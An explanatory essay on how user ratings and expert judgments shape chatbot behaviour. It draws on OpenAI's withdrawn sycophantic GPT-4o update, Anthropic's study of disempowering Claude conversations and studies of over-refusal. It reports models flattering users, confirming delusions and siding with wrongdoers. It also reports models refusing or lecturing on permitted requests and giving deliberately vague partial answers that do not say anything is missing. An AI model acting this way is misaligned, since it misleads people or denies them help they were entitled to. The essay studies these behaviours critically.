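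Users and experts were not entirely opposed, since user feedback after the launch was among the evidence that led OpenAI to withdraw the update. The testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, so in Coyne's terms they were extending the company's own judgment. An outside psychologist might have offered a different kind of evidence.

The testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. Suppose one update in five has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of flawed updates and 30% of sound ones. An update that made testers uneasy would then have a 40% chance of a serious flaw (0.16 / 0.40). That would justify delaying a release to investigate, though not scrapping it. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, too few to estimate the real rates.

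OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (a model's confident false statements) as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for interested users, and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

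### What users rated highly in conversations with Claude

One withdrawn update can't show how often users approve of answers that are bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They call a person disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values. The researchers could seldom tell someone's real values from a transcript, so they mostly measured whether a conversation could disempower the user.

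AI models did the grading. A small Claude model filtered out conversations with no apparent risk, such as most coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as having no potential for harm or mild, moderate or severe potential. The sample was about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To study approval, the researchers graded more than 500,000 other conversations from the previous year that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rates below are Anthropic's own summary of the findings:

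| What the chatbot might distort | A severe example | How common severe cases were | Thumbs-up rate, moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate, signs that harm had occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the chatbot on questions of right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
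| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Users usually asked for what they got, for example "what should I do" or "write this for me".

The last two columns compare different conversations. The researchers didn't follow anyone over time, so the columns can't show whether people approved of advice and then changed their minds after acting on it. One of the signs the researchers used to identify harmful actions was that the user expressed regret. For example, some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". People who complain in a conversation also tend to rate it badly. The finding on value judgments is even less certain, because the researchers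 found no confirmed examples to check the grader against.

The finding on beliefs is more worrying. Some users had apparently accepted a conspiracy theory and acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship, yet such conversations received more approval than average. Like Harsanyi's Ron, who wants the wrong drug for his pneumonia, these users can't report a mistake they haven't noticed, so a developer who relies on their ratings won't hear about it.

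### Who presses the button and who grades the harm

Most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. This can reverse a comparison between two answers. Suppose 1,000 people receive a flattering answer and 1,000 receive a frank one:

| | Flattering answer | Frank answer |
|---|---|---|
| People who are glad they got it | 600 | 700 |
| Share of them who press thumbs-up | 5% | 2% |
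| People who are not glad | 400 | 300 |
| Share of them who press thumbs-down | 2% | 6% |
| Thumbs-up as a share of all ratings | 79% | 44% |

In this example, more people are glad of the frank answer, but the flattering one easily wins in the ratings the developer sees. The example's numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for Claude. Anthropic says that its rated conversations probably over-represent very good and very bad experiences. The share of those conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude's behaviour got worse, users became more willing to confide in it, or people stopped rating basic failures as the models improved.

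The grades are uncertain too. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus 4.5 gave the same grade 74% of the time. It was within one level 96% of the time, but two people choosing at random from four levels would be that close 62.5% of the time. Fifty conversations are also too few to validate a rate of 1 in 1,300. If the grader wrongly marked one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases involving beliefs. The filter, by contrast, lowered the count by discarding about 12% of the moderate and severe cases.

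Some of the grades depend on a debatable idea of what is good for people. In one of the paper's invented test conversations, a divorcing father whose daughter is crying in her room begs Claude to tell him what to do tonight. In both candidate answers, Claude tells him to go and sit with her. In the answer graded as disempowering, Claude gives him a short plan for the evening. In the one graded as respecting his autonomy, Claude says that nobody can be certain what is right and asks what he would have needed at age eight. Many exhausted parents would prefer the plan, and they might well be right. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader sometimes graded identical advice differently only because one version included a phrase such as "but you know best".

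The researchers also tested whether a reward model would score disempowering answers higher than others. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. For each prompt, they then selected the answer scored highest by a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers in general. So selecting answers with this reward model didn't reproduce the preference for disempowering answers that appeared in users' ratings, but it didn't make such answers less common either.

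### Experiments on flattering advice

Random assignment avoids much of the uncertainty about who chooses to rate. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used it in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They first measured how readily 11 AI models take a user's side, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Voters had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

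In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in such a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns, and the researchers had set the chatbot to take one line or the other. The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

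| | Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the advice's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for more advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

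When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Using a warmer or more neutral style did not significantly change how much flattery affected people's views of the conflict. Telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but didn't protect them from its influence.

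The experiments show that people can rate advice more highly when it makes them less willing to apologize. They had no neutral reply for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from flattery, since criticism may also have contributed. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval.

Each participant also saw only one kind of reply. Paid raters usually compare two answers side by side, and a rater who sees a critical reply next to a flattering one might notice what the flattering one leaves out. The results therefore apply more directly to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings than to the comparisons used in most preference learning.

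In the live chats, nobody independent judged who had been at fault. Some participants may have been in the right, in which case the critical chatbot misled them into apologizing. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because outsiders had judged who was at fault. These were ordinary Reddit users with no training in ethics or psychology. They knew less about each dispute than the person who posted it, but they had nothing to gain from a particular answer. For this kind of question, a developer may not need experts, because lay raters who judge advice given to somebody else might do nearly as well.

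### When caution goes too far

A developer that distrusts users' approval can make the opposite mistake and end up with a model that refuses requests it should have answered, which researchers call over-refusal. For example, a nurse who asks which dose of a sedative is dangerous may get a refusal intended for someone planning an overdose.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 refused 56.77% of the factual questions that had an answer. When it did answer, it made fewer false statements than the other models. These refusals concerned uncertain facts, so the figure doesn't estimate how often models wrongly refuse nurses.

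Whether a refusal is excessive depends on what is at stake. Let q be the chance that an answer is wrong, b the benefit of a right answer and h the harm of a wrong one, and count a refusal as zero. Answering is better on average when (1 − q)b is greater than qh, which means when:

q < b / (b + h)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when the chance of error is below 10%. Domain experts can help estimate the harm, the benefit and the chance of error, though doctors who regularly treat overdoses may overestimate the danger of answering.

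To test how users feel about refusals, Nahar and colleagues asked 599 participants to each judge 18 exchanges containing true answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Explaining the refusals raised satisfaction only when refusals were rare. Participants did not have to act on any answer, so a false one did them no harm. People who had to take a medicine or sign a contract based on an answer might feel differently.

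*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines refusals over possible harm. The researchers asked 480 participants to imagine making requests with an innocent or a malicious motive. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. Participants preferred full answers with either motive, and the motive had almost no effect on their ratings.

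Users dislike justified refusals as well as unjustified ones, so their dislike of a refusal is poor evidence that it was unjustified. A developer who trained on their ratings would get a model that helped malicious users and guessed when it didn't know the answer.

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but leaves out the details someone could act on. This cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The six reward models they tested scored such answers too low, and the nine chatbots seldom gave them. But the researchers describe these answers as deliberately vague, with no statement that anything is missing. Users may have liked them partly because they didn't realize the answers were incomplete. An open refusal would serve the nurse better, because it at least makes clear that the information has to come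 from somewhere else.

Lecturing is harder to measure than refusing. Nahar and colleagues cite research by Pasch, who found that users gave substantially lower ratings to refusals made on ethical grounds. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites a study of "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get around a rule even if the rule is unjust or absurd. For example, a tenant who asks how to avoid a landlord's unlawful ban on visitors might be reminded to respect the tenancy agreement.

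None of these studies traces the refusals to expert raters. Developers also make models cautious to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, or to reduce false statements. Some indirect evidence suggests that experts' labels could make models cautious too. One psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study wanted explicit AI disclaimers, and a chatbot trained on that psychiatrist's labels would probably repeat them constantly.

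Another psychiatrist in that study worried about driving away people in distress, and Sharma and colleagues describe conversations that make this worry easy to understand. Users in a suicidal crisis angrily rejected every suggestion to call a helpline, and some said they had nobody else to talk to. These users would probably rate Claude more highly if it stopped mentioning helplines, but some might lose their best chance of getting help. If it only repeated the number, they might leave. Finding out which approach keeps more people safe would take evidence about what happened to them afterwards, which neither their ratings nor a clinician's score for a single reply can provide.

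### Asking users again later

OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight would deal with part of the problem. A developer could pick conversations at random, contact the users a month later with their permission, and ask whether they would want the same advice again. If most of them replied, random selection would remove much of the bias towards people who feel strongly enough to press a feedback button. The delay would give users time to discover whether they regretted the advice, and those who were refused an answer despite having a good reason to ask could explain how the refusal had harmed them.

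Later judgments have their own faults. If sound advice works out badly 20% of the time, a fifth of the people who follow it may regret it, even though the advice was right given what anyone knew at the time. Users who still believe a false story will keep approving of the chatbot that confirmed it. Someone who never apologized to a friend won't find out how the friend would have responded.

The developer still needs outside assessors for those cases, and it can test them more thoroughly than Sharma and colleagues tested theirs. Several clinicians and several lay people could read the same conversations without seeing the users' ratings or one another's grades. If the clinicians agreed that an answer was dangerous and the lay readers missed it, the developer would have a reason to rely on clinical training. If both groups saw the danger and only the user missed it, cheaper lay raters would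 be enough. If the clinicians disagreed about whether the father needed a plan or a question, the developer shouldn't treat an AI model's grade of that answer as a measurement of harm.
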